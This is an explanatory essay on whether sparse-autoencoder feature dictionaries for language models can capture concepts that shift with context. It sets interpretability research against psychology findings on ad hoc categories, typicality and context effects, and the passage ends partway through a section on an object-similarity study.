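# Can a fixed dictionary of features capture concepts that change with context?

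## What a feature dictionary is and what stays fixed in it

Interpretability is the study of the inner workings of trained neural networks. A language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). At each layer, it computes a long vector of numbers for every token. These vectors are the model's activations. Nobody assigns meanings to the numbers; whatever they represent is learned in training. A single position in the vector, called a neuron, often responds to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

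A feature dictionary is a list of directions in a model's activation space, chosen so that a weighted sum of a few of them should come close to any activation the model produces. Researchers give each entry a label, such as "Arabic text", and then read the model's state as a short list of labelled entries. They usually learn the dictionary with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained on the model's activations. Once training ends, the dictionary doesn't change. Human concepts seem less fixed, since people group the same objects differently as their goals change and form some categories on the spot, such as things to take from a burning house. Whether a fixed dictionary can describe concepts like these depends on what exactly is fixed.

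### Directions and superposition

Feature dictionaries are based on the linear representation hypothesis. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) traces the hypothesis's current popularity to a 2022 formulation by Nelson Elhage and colleagues: "Neural networks represent input features as directions in activation space." A feature here is a property that the model itself represents, such as the text being in French. If French has a direction, adding that direction to an activation should push the model towards French, and the length of the activation's projection onto it should roughly measure how strongly the property is present.

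Whether a probe finds a direction depends on which property it is trained to read. Neel Nanda and colleagues used linear probes (simple classifiers that read a property from activations) to study OthelloGPT, a small model that learned Othello from records of moves. As Lee and colleagues recount, probes for black against white discs reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes for "my disc" against "your disc" reached 99%. The direction for "mine" has a stable meaning, but that meaning is relative to whose turn it is, so the direction picks out black discs at one move and white discs at the next. Someone who looked only at Black's turns would have labelled it "black", which is wrong on White's turns.

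The other assumption is superposition, the hypothesis that networks fit in more features than they have dimensions by using directions that are not quite perpendicular. A layer has hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and text has far more properties than that. The overlap between directions causes some interference, which stays tolerable as long as few features are active at once.

The number of dimensions needed to store features depends on how the features have to be read back. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, consider m features of which at most k are active together. If any decoding procedure is allowed, on the order of k log(m/k) dimensions is enough. If a single dot product must recover each feature, the number of dimensions has to grow at least as fast as (k²/log k) log(m/k), and k² log m is enough. A layer can hold exponentially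 many features in both cases, but linear reading requires the number of dimensions to grow with roughly k² instead of k. Storing features as directions therefore doesn't guarantee that they can be read off linearly.

### The sparse autoencoder, with a small example

An SAE does two things to an activation x. It computes a code z, and from the code it rebuilds the activation:

z = f(W(x − b))

x̂ = Dz + b

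Here b is a learned offset, W is the encoder matrix with one row per dictionary entry, and f is a function that sets most of the results to zero. The columns of D are the directions. Each entry of the dictionary is a latent, and z lists how strongly each latent is active. (Many SAEs also add a second offset inside f, which acts as a threshold.) Training adjusts all of these to make the following loss small on average:

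‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the latent strengths, and λ sets the trade-off between error and sparsity. Trainers usually hold every column of D at length one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that otherwise the SAE could double the length of each column, halve the strengths and lower the penalty without becoming any sparser. A common variant, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest entries of f.

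Take two-dimensional activations and a dictionary of three latents with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Let b be (1, 1), let the rows of W be these directions, and let f keep only the largest entry. Suppose a word's activation is (4, 5). Subtracting b leaves (3, 4). The dot products with the three rows are 3, 4 and 5, so the code is (0, 0, 5). Multiplying the third direction by 5 and adding b back gives (4, 5), which reconstructs the activation exactly.

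The code (3, 4, 0) is just as exact, but its strengths add up to 7 rather than 5. With λ at 0.1, its loss is 0.7 rather than 0.5. Both codes have zero reconstruction error, so the difference in loss comes entirely from the sparsity penalty.

In another sentence, the same word has the activation (3, 1). Subtracting b leaves (2, 0), the dot products are 2, 0 and 1.2, and the code is (2, 0, 0). This code shares no active latents with the first, although the SAE has not changed. In a transformer, the standard design for language models, attention carries information from earlier tokens into the current token's vector, so "bank" after "river" and "bank" after "investment" already have different activations when the SAE receives them.

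In *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) looked for this effect in GPT-2 small. They used 1,112 pairs of sentences that share a word, half with the word in the same sense and half in different senses, and compared the strongest latent in each sentence. For "space" in a sentence about astronauts, the strongest latent promoted words like "flight" and "gravity". For the space between someone's teeth, it promoted "Layout" and "vacated". For "ball" in the sporting sense, it promoted "player" and "handler", but for the formal dance it promoted mostly word fragments such as "oons". Across different-sense pairs, the codes were further apart than the raw activations. But distance between codes isn't enough to show that an SAE captures word senses, because an SAE that activates at random gets the best possible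 score for separating them. Minegishi and colleagues therefore also check that the same sense keeps the same latent.

An earlier use of sparse coding lacked this flexibility. *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy* (2016) applied a dictionary of about 2,000 directions to static word vectors, which give each word one vector for all its uses. A word such as "tie" or "spring" had at most five directions to cover all its senses, and those directions stayed the same in every sentence.

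SAEs for language models followed some years later. In October 2023, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic trained them on 8 billion activations from a one-layer model, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents. Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues developed the approach independently around the same time. In 2024, Anthropic scaled it up to 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet and found one for the Golden Gate Bridge. Strengthening that latent drew the model's answers towards the bridge. The same year, OpenAI trained SAEs on GPT-4, and Google DeepMind released a large public set called Gemma Scope. New variants soon followed, most of them designed to reduce error at the same sparsity. Later research has focused more on failures, such as latents that never activate and feature splitting, in which one latent in a small dictionary becomes several in a larger one.

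### Four things that could be fixed

The clearest candidate for what stays fixed is the list of directions, D. After training, D is the same for every token of every text, but it varies between training runs, so it is not the only possible dictionary for the model. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose compared SAEs on Llama-3-8B that differed only in their random starting point and found that 30% of latents recurred between runs.

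The equations don't fix what a direction means. A person or another language model reads the passages on which a latent is most active and writes a label for it. Everyone who then uses the label assumes that it holds wherever the latent is active, including in kinds of text the labeller never saw. That assumption could be wrong even if every number in D stays the same.

Some SAEs also fix how many latents each token may use, a design choice that is fairly easy to relax. A TopK SAE allows the same number, commonly between 32 and 150, for a comma as for a dense technical term. BatchTopK fixes the total number for a batch of tokens, so some tokens can use more than others. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent and doesn't fix the number.

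Finally, the encoder is fixed. It applies the same W and f to one activation at a time and ignores neighbouring tokens, which amounts to assuming independence over time. It also makes a quick estimate of the code, where older dictionary methods would run a search. In the example, suppose an activation is (3, 2) after subtracting b. Two codes with two active latents rebuild it exactly: (3, 2, 0) and (1.5, 0, 2.5). The encoder above, if allowed two latents, computes 3, 2 and 3.4, keeps the first and third, and rebuilds (5.04, 2.72). This large error comes from the encoder, since the same directions can rebuild the activation exactly.

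Better rows would help. With (1, −0.75) for the first latent and (0, 1.25) for the third, the dot products are exactly 1.5 and 2.5. Garg and colleagues use a pair of features for "cat" and "happy" to make the same point, that the vector used to read a feature has to be perpendicular to the other feature's direction but need not match the direction of the feature it reads. No set of rows can do this perfectly for three directions in a plane, so the function f and the sparsity of the code have to correct the remaining error. Bricken and colleagues still had reason to prefer the weaker encoder, because a powerful search might recover features from the activations that the model itself cannot extract.

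Evidence that concepts change with context can count against one of these four without counting against the others. If a new context only makes some latents stronger and others weaker, it counts against none of them, because the code is supposed to vary. If a latent tracks one property in contracts and another in recipes, its meaning has changed even though D has not. If a situation involves more properties than the quota allows, the quota is too low for it. If the model forms a concept along a direction that no short combination of entries approximates, the list of entries is inadequate.

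### Why good reconstruction settles little

Checking how well a dictionary rebuilds activations from unusual contexts is too easy a test of whether it captures concepts that change with context. Any two non-parallel directions in a plane can rebuild every point in it if their strengths can be negative. If strengths can't be negative, adding the two opposite directions is enough. Likewise, in thousands of dimensions, a dictionary that spans the space can rebuild an activation from any context, given enough latents. At the other extreme, a wide enough dictionary could hold one entry for each data point. Every code would then have a single active latent, but we would learn nothing about the model.

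Trained SAEs fall between these extremes, but the same worry applies to them. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time and some far more frequent than others. Four types of SAE each explained about 71% of the variance, the usual measure of reconstruction. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, nearly all from among the most frequent, and TopK recovered 43%. When all directions were equally frequent, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, so recovery is at least possible. On real activations from the model Gemma-2-2B, they forced each direction to stay within about 37 degrees of a random starting point. Variance explained fell only from 0.85 to 0.79, a small drop given that this limit, though fairly loose, left little room for the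 directions to move toward the model's features.

A high explained-variance score can also hide a large error. In many models a few enormous values, known as massive activations, put most of the variance along one direction. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) reports SAEs for the model Qwen-2.5-7B that explain 99.96% of the variance while missing 33% of the variance outside that direction. If a share w of the variance lies along the dominant direction and the SAE gets that part right, the fraction of variance it misses elsewhere is 1/(1 − w) times the fraction it misses overall, here about 890 times. Massive activations can be much the same whatever the input, so most of what a particular context adds should lie outside the dominant direction, where errors barely affect the score.

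Delisle and Tan also found the toy example's ambiguity at full scale. A TopK SAE can reconstruct the dominant direction exactly in infinitely many ways, and different training runs learn different ones. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 latents that mattered most to the model's predictions had no counterpart in another run. Adding a penalty on latent strengths raised the share of the top 50 with a match from about 6% to 95%, with almost no change in sparsity or reconstruction error. Two dictionaries can therefore have similar sparsity and reconstruction error but contain different features. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) conclude more generally in *Position* that a sparse basis with low reconstruction error is evidence only of association, and that interpretable latents do not make the basis unique.

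For concepts that change with context, the useful tests are whether the code stays short in the new context and whether its latents still match their labels.

### The weak and strong feature hypotheses

*The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* (Lewis Smith, 2024) separates two readings of the linear representation hypothesis. Smith calls a direction in the model's space an "atom" and keeps "feature" for the property it may stand for. The weak reading is that some or many of the features that networks use have atoms, and the strong reading is that "all (or the vast majority of)" them do. Smith then adds an assumption that researchers often leave unstated, monosemanticity, which is that each atom stands for one thing that a person could understand in isolation. If the strong reading and monosemanticity both hold, a large enough catalogue of features would describe the model completely.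 Either could hold without the other. For example, a network might compute entirely with atoms but use some of them for internal bookkeeping, like the counter in a program's loop, that corresponds to nothing in the text.

Much evidence supports the weak reading, including findings on sentiment and on the latitude and longitude of places. It is also hard to refute because, as Lee and colleagues complain, a defender can always reply that a counterexample was not one of the "some". They would replace it with claims that specify the model, layer, feature and data, and whether the model uses the information or only contains it.

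The strong reading now has definite counterexamples. Joshua Engels and colleagues found that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, and Róbert Csordás and colleagues found an older type of network that stores a token's position in nested shells. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the strong claim "almost certainly false" for transformer language models. That verdict fits the version with an unqualified "all", which is how Lee and colleagues restate the claim. Smith's own wording allows exceptions, and these few counterexamples do not show that most features lack a direction.

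Smith doubts the strong reading for a different reason. A system can behave as if it knew something without representing it anywhere. The chess program AlphaZero may choose one move over another because of a long search through possible continuations, without any part of the program containing the reason. A dictionary would then have no entry for that reason, however many directions it lists.

Smith's objection to monosemanticity bears most directly on context. Smith argues that a feature's meaning is its use in the network, and sees no particular reason for that use to be the same everywhere. In small Pythia models processing relative clauses, several latents seemed to track whether a noun was singular or plural. But the passages that activated those latents most strongly across the whole dataset suggested something more specific, so a label based only on those passages would have been too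 narrow for what the latents did in the clauses. Smith offers this informal observation as a toy example. Still, the directions and the encoder were the same in both settings, and a single label would not have fit both.

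## How people's categories change with goals and context

In the 1970s, psychologists found that people's categories have a stable internal structure. Eleanor Rosch and colleagues asked participants to rate how good an example each item was of its category, usually on a scale from 1 to 7. Psychologists call this the item's typicality. A robin is a very typical bird and an ostrich is a less typical one, though both are birds.

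Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*, had people list the properties of category members and compared the lists with typicality ratings. The most typical members shared the most properties with the rest of their category and the fewest with other categories. Rosch's explanation was that properties come in clusters. For example, an animal with feathers is much more likely to fly and build nests than to swim and have gills. Categories such as "bird" follow these clusters, so a person can learn them once and use them in any situation. People who train a sparse autoencoder hope that the features in its dictionary will also apply in any context once learned.

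Rosch's average ratings have replicated well. In *Some New Evidence for Concept Stability*, Scott (2003) collected ratings from 31 students for six of Rosch's categories, including furniture, toys and weapons. Although the two studies were nearly thirty years and 3,000 miles apart, the students' average ratings correlated with those of Rosch's 209 participants at between 0.81 and 0.97.

### Categories made for a goal

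People form some categories to reach a goal, and these cut across the usual clusters of things with similar properties. Children, a dog, a stereo and a blanket have little in common, but they are all things to take out of a burning house. Barsalou (1983) called such sets "ad hoc categories" in a paper of the same name. Most people rarely think of them.

Lawrence Barsalou first tested whether these categories have typical members. Twelve students read short stories about people with goals. In one, Roy has double-crossed the Mafia in Las Vegas and needs a way to avoid being killed. The students then ranked six options, from moving to the mountains of Mexico to staying put, by how well they fitted the category. Agreement between any two students averaged 0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement. Obvious non-members in the lists, such as getting convicted of murder as a way to make friends, raised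 this average. Among clear members only, it was 0.54.

Agreement of 0.54 is about as high as it gets for ordinary categories. Barsalou compared nine ad hoc categories with nine common ones, such as fruit and tools, and found that people agreed about typicality to the same degree in both. The two kinds differed in how easily people could retrieve them from memory.

| Measure | Common categories | Ad hoc categories | Unrelated words |
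|---|---|---|---|
| Average agreement between two people's typicality ratings | 0.50 | 0.56 | – |
| People who named the most popular example | 84% | 56% | – |
| Words recalled without cues | 58% | 42% | 33% |
| Groups with at least one word recalled, out of 12 | 9.4 | 7.3 | 7.3 |
| Ease of finding a label without a story, from 1 to 7 | 6.9 | 4.3 | 2.0 |
| Ease of finding a label with a story, from 1 to 7 | 6.8 | 6.3 | 1.3 |

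In the recall test, 36 students saw 48 words in groups of four. Some saw groups from common categories and some saw groups from ad hoc categories, with the category's name shown before each group. The rest saw groups of unrelated words. Barsalou matched the three lists for how frequent the words were and how easily people could picture them. Students with ad hoc categories remembered no more groups than students with unrelated words did, but they recalled more words from each group they remembered, 2.7 out of four rather than 2.2. The ad hoc categories helped students organise the words, but students had trouble recalling the categories themselves. When Barsalou supplied the category names as cues, recall rose from 42% to 59%.

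The last two rows of the table come from a test in which 24 students saw sets of four items and tried to name the category each set belonged to. One ad hoc set consisted of getting involved in local politics, getting rich, having a garage sale and going to school. Half the students first read a story about someone with a relevant goal, such as Martin, who has moved to California and has no friends there. Between them, the 12 students who read no stories named an average of nearly six different categories for each ad hoc set, compared with just over two for the 12 who read the stories. The stories didn't make fruit, birds or sports easier to label, because students saw those categories at once.

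These were small experiments on categories that Barsalou had picked by intuition, and Barsalou drew no conclusions about ad hoc categories in general. They also mix two kinds of category, one of which is harder to capture with a fixed list of properties. "Things that can float" and "things that have a smell" each depend on a single property. People may never have grouped a basketball with a sailboat, but they already knew that both float, so the category can be new to them without requiring a new property. A list that includes floating covers it in every situation. "Ways to make friends" is harder because no obvious single property picks out both a garage sale and a card club.

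### Typical for what?

If the members of an ad hoc category don't resemble each other, something other than resemblance must make some of them more typical than others. Scott recounts that Barsalou compared four possible predictors of typicality in 1985: similarity to the other members, closeness to an ideal, how often people thought an item served as a member of the category, and how familiar the item was. For categories of objects, similarity to the other members was the best predictor. For goal-based categories, closeness to an ideal and frequency as a member were much better predictors.

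An ideal is a property that would make a category member serve the goal as well as possible. For foods to eat on a diet, the ideal is zero calories. Hardly any food has zero calories, so nobody could discover this ideal by averaging over the members. Barsalou's encyclopedia article *Ad Hoc Categories* (2026) reports that later research found ideals in common categories too. People judge how typical a vegetable is partly by how nutritious it is and partly by how much it resembles other vegetables.

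Barsalou also tried to show that the same category could have either kind of structure. Participants studied two groups of invented people, each described by how often they did five things, such as dancing, jogging or reading the newspaper. Some participants were told that the groups were physical education teachers and current events teachers, and others that they were "Q programmers" and "Z programmers". Typicality tracked how often a person did one activity, jogging or reading the newspaper, when the groups were labeled as teachers, but overall resemblance to the group when they were labeled as programmers.

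Scott objects that the first group of participants already had ideas about teachers while the second had none about Q programmers, so the two groups were not organising the same concept. That seems right. The experiment shows that a label can change which properties people use to judge identical descriptions. This is a weaker claim than saying that one concept changed its structure.

### How far people agree with each other and themselves

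In a 1987 chapter, Barsalou questioned whether Rosch's typicality ratings were as stable as they looked. Across 20 groups of participants, the average correlation between two people's ratings ranged from 0.30 to 0.60, while Rosch had reported correlations above 0.90. Both results were correct. Rosch had split her participants into two halves and correlated the halves' average ratings, and averaging hides differences between individuals.

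Averaging removes individual differences. If any two people's ratings correlate at r, the standard formula for the expected correlation between the averages of two groups of n people is

nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)

If two people's rankings correlate at 0.45, the middle of Barsalou's range, the average rankings of two groups of 15 should correlate at 0.92, and those of two groups of 100 at 0.99. In Scott's data on ten categories, the split-half correlation for the 31 students averaged 0.90, but individual students' rankings correlated with each other at only 0.51. A stable average is therefore poor evidence that each person holds the same ranking.

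People also disagree with their own earlier ratings. A blog summary of the chapter, *Barsalou* (2012), reports that a person's first and second ratings correlate at about 0.92 after an hour, 0.87 after a day and 0.80 after a week or more. Scott gives a correlation of about 0.80 for every delay longer than an hour. Barsalou concluded that concepts are "temporary constructs in working memory that are tailored to current situations".

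A correlation of 0.80 is weak evidence for such a strong conclusion. Scott points out that people gave highly typical and highly atypical items much the same ratings both times, and that most of the disagreement was about items in the middle. On a 7-point scale, someone could rate one of those items 3 one week and 5 the next without having changed their mind about anything. Barsalou's own later work found less variation when people ranked items instead of rating them.

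Careless use of the scale doesn't easily explain why agreement falls with time, though, since people should be about as careless after an hour as after a week. Agreement may be higher after an hour partly because people still remember some of their first answers.

People vary much more when they have to produce answers themselves than when they rate items they are given. Francis Bellezza had participants list members of categories twice, a week apart. The overlap was 0.69 between a person's two lists and 0.44 between different people's lists. When participants listed the properties of things, the figures were only about 0.50 and 0.20. Scott takes the higher agreement for ratings as a sign that people consult some stable knowledge when an item is in front of them. Rating is also an easier task, because the experimenter has already chosen the items. Bellezza's figures are a problem for anyone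 who wants a definitive list of the properties in a concept, since the list depends on who writes it and when.

Scott also tested whether ratings depend on the surrounding items. In the usual method, people fill in a booklet with all the animals on one page and all the fish on another, so they could work out from the list what the experimenter means by "animal". Scott gave 32 students such booklets. The 31 students already mentioned saw 200 items from ten categories one at a time on a screen, in a different random order for each student. The two groups' average ratings correlated at 0.90 to 0.95 for the four categories that both groups rated. Scott concluded that people retrieve an unchanging concept when they see a category's name.

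The averages can't show whether the preceding items had an effect, because each student at a screen saw a different sequence and any effect would largely cancel out. Agreement between individual students is more informative, and it dropped a little without the booklets, from 0.46 to 0.39. Nearly all of the drop came from "animal" and "fish", while "monster" and "superhero" hardly changed. Scott suggests that the first two words are ambiguous, since "fish" can mean an organism or a kind of meat and "animal" may or may not include humans, so students without a list had to guess which sense was meant. This explanation is plausible, and it means that the list helped settle the sense of an ambiguous word.

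### Words in sentences

Sentences have a clearer effect than lists. In a 1982 experiment, Barsalou had people read a sentence and then decide quickly whether a property was true of something in it. They were faster to confirm that a roof can be walked on if they had just read about a roof creaking under a repairman. But they confirmed that skunks smell just as fast whether or not the sentence about a skunk mentioned its stink.

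Barsalou concluded that some properties come to mind whenever people think of a thing, and others only when the context makes them relevant. In Barsalou's later example, "basketball" may always bring "round" to mind, but "floats" only when there is water nearby.

Richard Barclay, John Bransford and colleagues (1974) found a related effect in memory. Some participants heard that a man lifted a piano, and others heard that a man tuned one. Later, the cue "something heavy" helped people recall the piano more if they had heard about lifting, and "something with a nice sound" helped more if they had heard about tuning. The people who heard about tuning presumably still knew that pianos are heavy, so the difference was in their memory of the sentence.

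In 1983, Emilie Roth and Edward Shoben tested whether context changes how typical people find members of a category. Participants read that two secretaries gossiped as they drank a beverage during their midmorning break, and then rated how well various drinks fitted the beverage in the sentence. Without such a context, people rate coffee and tea as rather atypical beverages, but these participants rated them as much more typical.

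Ratings like these can lead people to reason about what the experimenter wants, so Roth and Shoben also measured reading times. *Context and Structure in Conceptual Combination* (Medin and Shoben, 1988) describes the experiment. Participants read that Mary was very fond of ducks. They read this faster after a sentence about Mary seeing a bird swimming than after a neutral one about her watching a bird all day, and slowest after one about a bird on a telephone wire. People normally read about typical members of a category faster than about atypical ones, but here that advantage appeared only after the neutral sentence. Once the context pointed to a kind of bird, typicality ratings collected without context no longer predicted reading speed.

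A change of viewpoint has a similar effect. Barsalou and a colleague asked American students to judge how typical members of a category were from the viewpoint of a Chinese person, a French person, a businessperson or a hippie. The students rated robins and sparrows as highly typical birds from an American viewpoint, and swans and peacocks as highly typical from a Chinese one. Students who took the same viewpoint agreed with each other, but agreement between viewpoints was low. Even if the students were wrong about Chinese people, they produced a different ranking on request without learning anything new about birds.

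Scott objects that the concept of a beverage may stay the same, and that people in the experiment may be rating drinks against a narrower concept they have just put together, such as beverages that secretaries drink in the morning. Typicality ratings can't rule this out. But this explanation still requires flexibility, because people must be able to assemble the narrower concept within seconds and use it to understand the next sentence. If Scott is right, a fixed list of features might do better than the experiments suggest, provided that combinations of its entries can represent the concepts people assemble.

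Combining concepts can change which features people consider typical. Medin and Shoben found that people think small spoons are more typical than large ones, but large wooden spoons are more typical than small wooden ones. Learning that a spoon is wooden changes the size people expect, probably because they think of cooking. Context can also reverse similarity judgements. People judged grey closer to white than to black when thinking about hair, but closer to black than to white when thinking about clouds. A fixed set of distances between the three colours would therefore be wrong for either hair or clouds.

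Context affects how typical a category's members seem more than it affects what belongs to the category. Coffee may become a better or worse example of a beverage, but people still count it as one. Hampton, Dubois and Yeh (2006) told participants to classify things for either practical or technical purposes. These instructions changed what people included only in the one condition where they also implied a particular situation. Asking participants to talk through the task didn't increase the effect.

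### The set of choices

One of the best-known claims about context is that the similarity between two things depends on what else is available. In 1977 Amos Tversky asked people which of three countries was most similar to Austria. When the options were Sweden, Poland and Hungary, 49% chose Sweden and 36% chose Hungary. When Norway replaced Poland, only 14% chose Sweden and 60% chose Hungary.

Tversky proposed that people group the countries they see and then give more importance to whatever defines the groups. When the choices included Poland and Hungary, both in the Soviet bloc, people grouped Austria with neutral Sweden. When they included Sweden and Norway, both Scandinavian, people grouped Austria with Hungary. On this account, the similarity between Austria and Sweden actually falls when Norway appears.

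A simpler explanation accounts for most of the change. Norway resembles Sweden, so it may take votes from Sweden, just as Poland may take votes from Hungary. Sweden and Norway together received 40% in the second set, against 49% for Sweden alone in the first. Hungary received 60% in the second set, against 51% for Hungary and Poland together in the first. If similar countries split votes, Tversky's explanation has to account for only 9 percentage points, rather than the 35 by which Sweden fell.

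Ellen Evers and Daniël Lakens tested this in 2014 with two preregistered replications, fixing their methods and analyses in advance. They reproduced Tversky's effect, but at an average of only 4.75%. When they removed vote-sharing, they found no sign of an effect in the combined data. The claim that similarity changes with context doesn't depend on Tversky's experiment, since the reversal between hair and clouds doesn't involve competing options. But his countries are weak evidence for that claim, and they better illustrate how a choice can change while the judgement behind it stays the same.

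### Evidence from brain scans

Judgements and choices come at the end of a long process, but researchers can use brain imaging to look for effects of context earlier on. Two experiments have used representational similarity analysis to compare patterns of brain activity with what people were thinking about. In this method, researchers measure how similar the activity in a small region is for every pair of items, then check whether items that are close in meaning, or in usefulness, also have similar patterns.

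In *Context free and context-dependent conceptual representation in the brain*, Gao, Zheng and colleagues (2022) scanned 28 people as they read pairs of nouns, one word at a time, and judged whether the two were related. The 192 pairs ranged from obviously related, such as dog and leash, to remotely related, such as dog and keyboard. The researchers measured meaning with two older language models. Word2vec gives each word a single vector regardless of context, while ELMo gives a word a vector that depends on the words around it. They removed from ELMo's measure whatever its context-free bottom layer could explain.

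The context-free measure matched activity in one region, the left supramarginal gyrus, which helps to hold words in short-term memory. It matched only for the first word of a pair, and only when the person later judged the words unrelated. When people found a connection, the context-dependent measure of the second word's meaning matched activity in the left angular gyrus and in left frontal regions involved in controlled retrieval. In a separate analysis, this measure also matched activity in part of the left temporal lobe that many researchers regard as a hub for concepts.

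So the brain seems to keep a word's general meaning available until a link turns up, and then to represent a more specific meaning. The failure to find context-free meaning elsewhere in the brain is harder to interpret, because scans are noisy and word2vec and ELMo differ in more than their use of context. For example, they were trained on different texts. A better match with ELMo in some region could partly reflect these other differences.

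Castegnetti, Zurita and De Martino (2021), in *How usefulness shapes neural representations during goal-directed behavior*, had participants rate the same 120 everyday objects for two different goals. Participants imagined that they had crashed a cargo plane on a desert island, and rated how useful each object from the cargo would be for lighting a signal fire and for anchoring a boat. A wooden chair, for example, is good for burning but useless as an anchor, while a safe is the reverse. The two sets of ratings were almost unrelated, with an average correlation of 0.12.

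The next day, 30 participants imagined using the objects for one goal or the other while in a scanner. On some trials they chose between two objects, and their choices followed the usefulness ratings for the current goal and were unrelated to the ratings for the other goal or to the objects' price.

In visual areas at the back of the brain, an object produced similar activity patterns under both goals. Other visual areas tracked what the objects were made of. In several parts of the prefrontal cortex, objects had similar patterns if they were similarly useful for the current goal, so a wooden chair and a metal chair could have similar patterns under one goal and very different patterns under the other. Some visual areas also tracked usefulness, so the brain areas didn't divide cleanly into those for seeing and those for evaluating.

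Castegnetti and colleagues then asked whether the brain uses the same pattern for "useful" when the goal changes. They trained a classifier to tell high from low usefulness using brain activity recorded while people thought about one goal, then tested it on activity recorded while they thought about the other. Chance accuracy was 50%. In the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region that researchers associate with value, accuracy was 51.8% within a goal and 52.0% across goals. In the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, it was 54.3% within a goal but fell to 50.0% across goals.

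These accuracies are barely above chance, and the difference between regions was not statistically significant, so they are weak evidence. Still, the result in the ventromedial region suggests how a fixed code could handle changing goals. The pattern for "useful for what I'm doing now" could stay the same while the objects that produce it change, much as OthelloGPT's direction for "my disc" applies to different discs on different turns.

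### Changed judgements and changed knowledge

Most of these experiments measured how people used their knowledge in a particular situation. Barsalou's 1983 model shows how that use can vary while the knowledge stays the same. In the model, memory is a network of concepts and properties connected by links of different strengths. When someone thinks of a basketball in a lake, activation spreads from both "basketball" and "water", and "floats" becomes active enough to enter the person's thinking. The link between basketballs and floating existed before this and remains afterwards. An item's typicality then depends on how well its active properties match those of the category.

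This explains the roof, the beverage and the American students' Chinese birds without assuming any change in long-term memory. It also fits what stays the same across contexts: the properties that always come to mind, the most and least typical members, and, for the most part, what belongs to the category. The cause of the drift in people's ratings over a week is less clear. It might be changes in which properties are active, small changes in the links, or the way people use rating scales, and two sets of ratings aren't enough to tell which.

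Links in the model get stronger with use, so a category that someone needs often should stop being ad hoc. Someone who travels every week doesn't have to work out what belongs in a suitcase each time. In the 2026 article, Barsalou argues that even "food" began as an ad hoc category. It groups some plants, animals and manufactured things because people can eat them, and it became so important that it has its own word. Barsalou uses the term "goal-derived categories" for the wider class, which includes both new and familiar ones. He treats them separately from the broader claim that people build every concept anew each time they use it.

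In 1999, Brian Ross and Gregory Murphy reported seven studies of how people use familiar categories to think about food. People grouped foods both by kind, such as meats and vegetables, and by occasion, such as breakfast foods and snacks, and the same food could belong to both sorts of group. People who were free to sort foods as they liked mostly sorted them by kind. Groupings by occasion came to mind less readily than groupings by kind, but more readily than new ad hoc categories.

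People relied on different groupings for different questions. They reasoned from other foods of the same kind to guess what a food was made of, and from foods for the same occasion to guess when someone would eat it. Someone can treat eggs as a breakfast food in one answer and as an animal product in the next without learning anything new, because both groupings were already in memory and the question determined which one was useful.

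## Explaining the change: reweighted properties or new ones

Someone who treats eggs as a breakfast food in one answer and as an animal product in the next may be describing eggs by the same properties both times but changing how much each property counts. Or they may be adding a property that played no part in their earlier description, perhaps one they didn't have before. A fixed dictionary can capture a change in weights, because its entries stay the same and only the way someone reads them changes. It can capture a new property only if some combination of its entries already expresses it.

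### The same properties with new weights

The standard formula for reweighting comes from work that Robert Nosofsky published in 1986. Each object is a list of numbers, one for each property, and the similarity of objects x and y is

s = exp(−c Σ w_k |x_k − y_k|)

Here x_k and y_k are the two objects' values on property k, and w_k is that property's weight. The weights add up to 1. The constant c sets how quickly similarity falls as the differences grow. Two objects with identical values have a similarity of 1, and very different objects have a similarity near 0. A change of goal changes only the weights.

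In an example with two properties, heavy and musical, a piano is (0.9, 1.0), a sofa is (0.8, 0) and a violin is (0.1, 1.0). Heaviness matters most to someone moving house, so the weights might be (0.9, 0.1). The weighted difference between the piano and the sofa is then 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1.0 = 0.19, and with c = 2 their similarity is exp(−0.38), or about 0.68. For a concert, the weights might be (0.1, 0.9).

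| Goal | Weights (heavy, musical) | Piano and sofa | Piano and violin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving house | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.68 | 0.24 |
| Giving a concert | (0.1, 0.9) | 0.16 | 0.85 |

The piano goes from resembling the sofa to resembling the violin, although its own values are the same in both rows.

Reweighting works only if the list includes enough properties. People judged grey closer to white for hair and closer to black for clouds, and no weight on brightness alone can produce that reversal. Adding properties like "sign of age" and "sign of rain" makes it possible. A photo album and a phone book are both light and silent, so in the example both would be (0.1, 0). Their similarity is then 1 whatever the weights, yet most people would save only the album from a burning house. Reweighting can separate the two only if the list includes a property such as "irreplaceable".

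Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2026), in *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment*, credit Nosofsky with showing that distances between objects can match human judgements very well once context-specific weights rescale the properties. But Nosofsky's objects were semicircles that differed only in size and in the angle of a line inside them, so there was little doubt about which properties to list. Psychologists spent decades testing models of categorisation on similarly simple artificial stimuli with few dimensions, as Battleday, Peterson and Griffiths (2020) point out in *Capturing human categorization of natural images*. Results from such stimuli don't establish whether a manageable list of properties exists for real objects.

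### A short list for 1,854 objects

The best evidence for such a list comes from Martin Hebart and colleagues, who published a first version in 2020. They showed people pictures of three objects and asked which was the odd one out. The 1,854 objects form 1.06 billion possible sets of three, and the researchers collected answers for 1.46 million.

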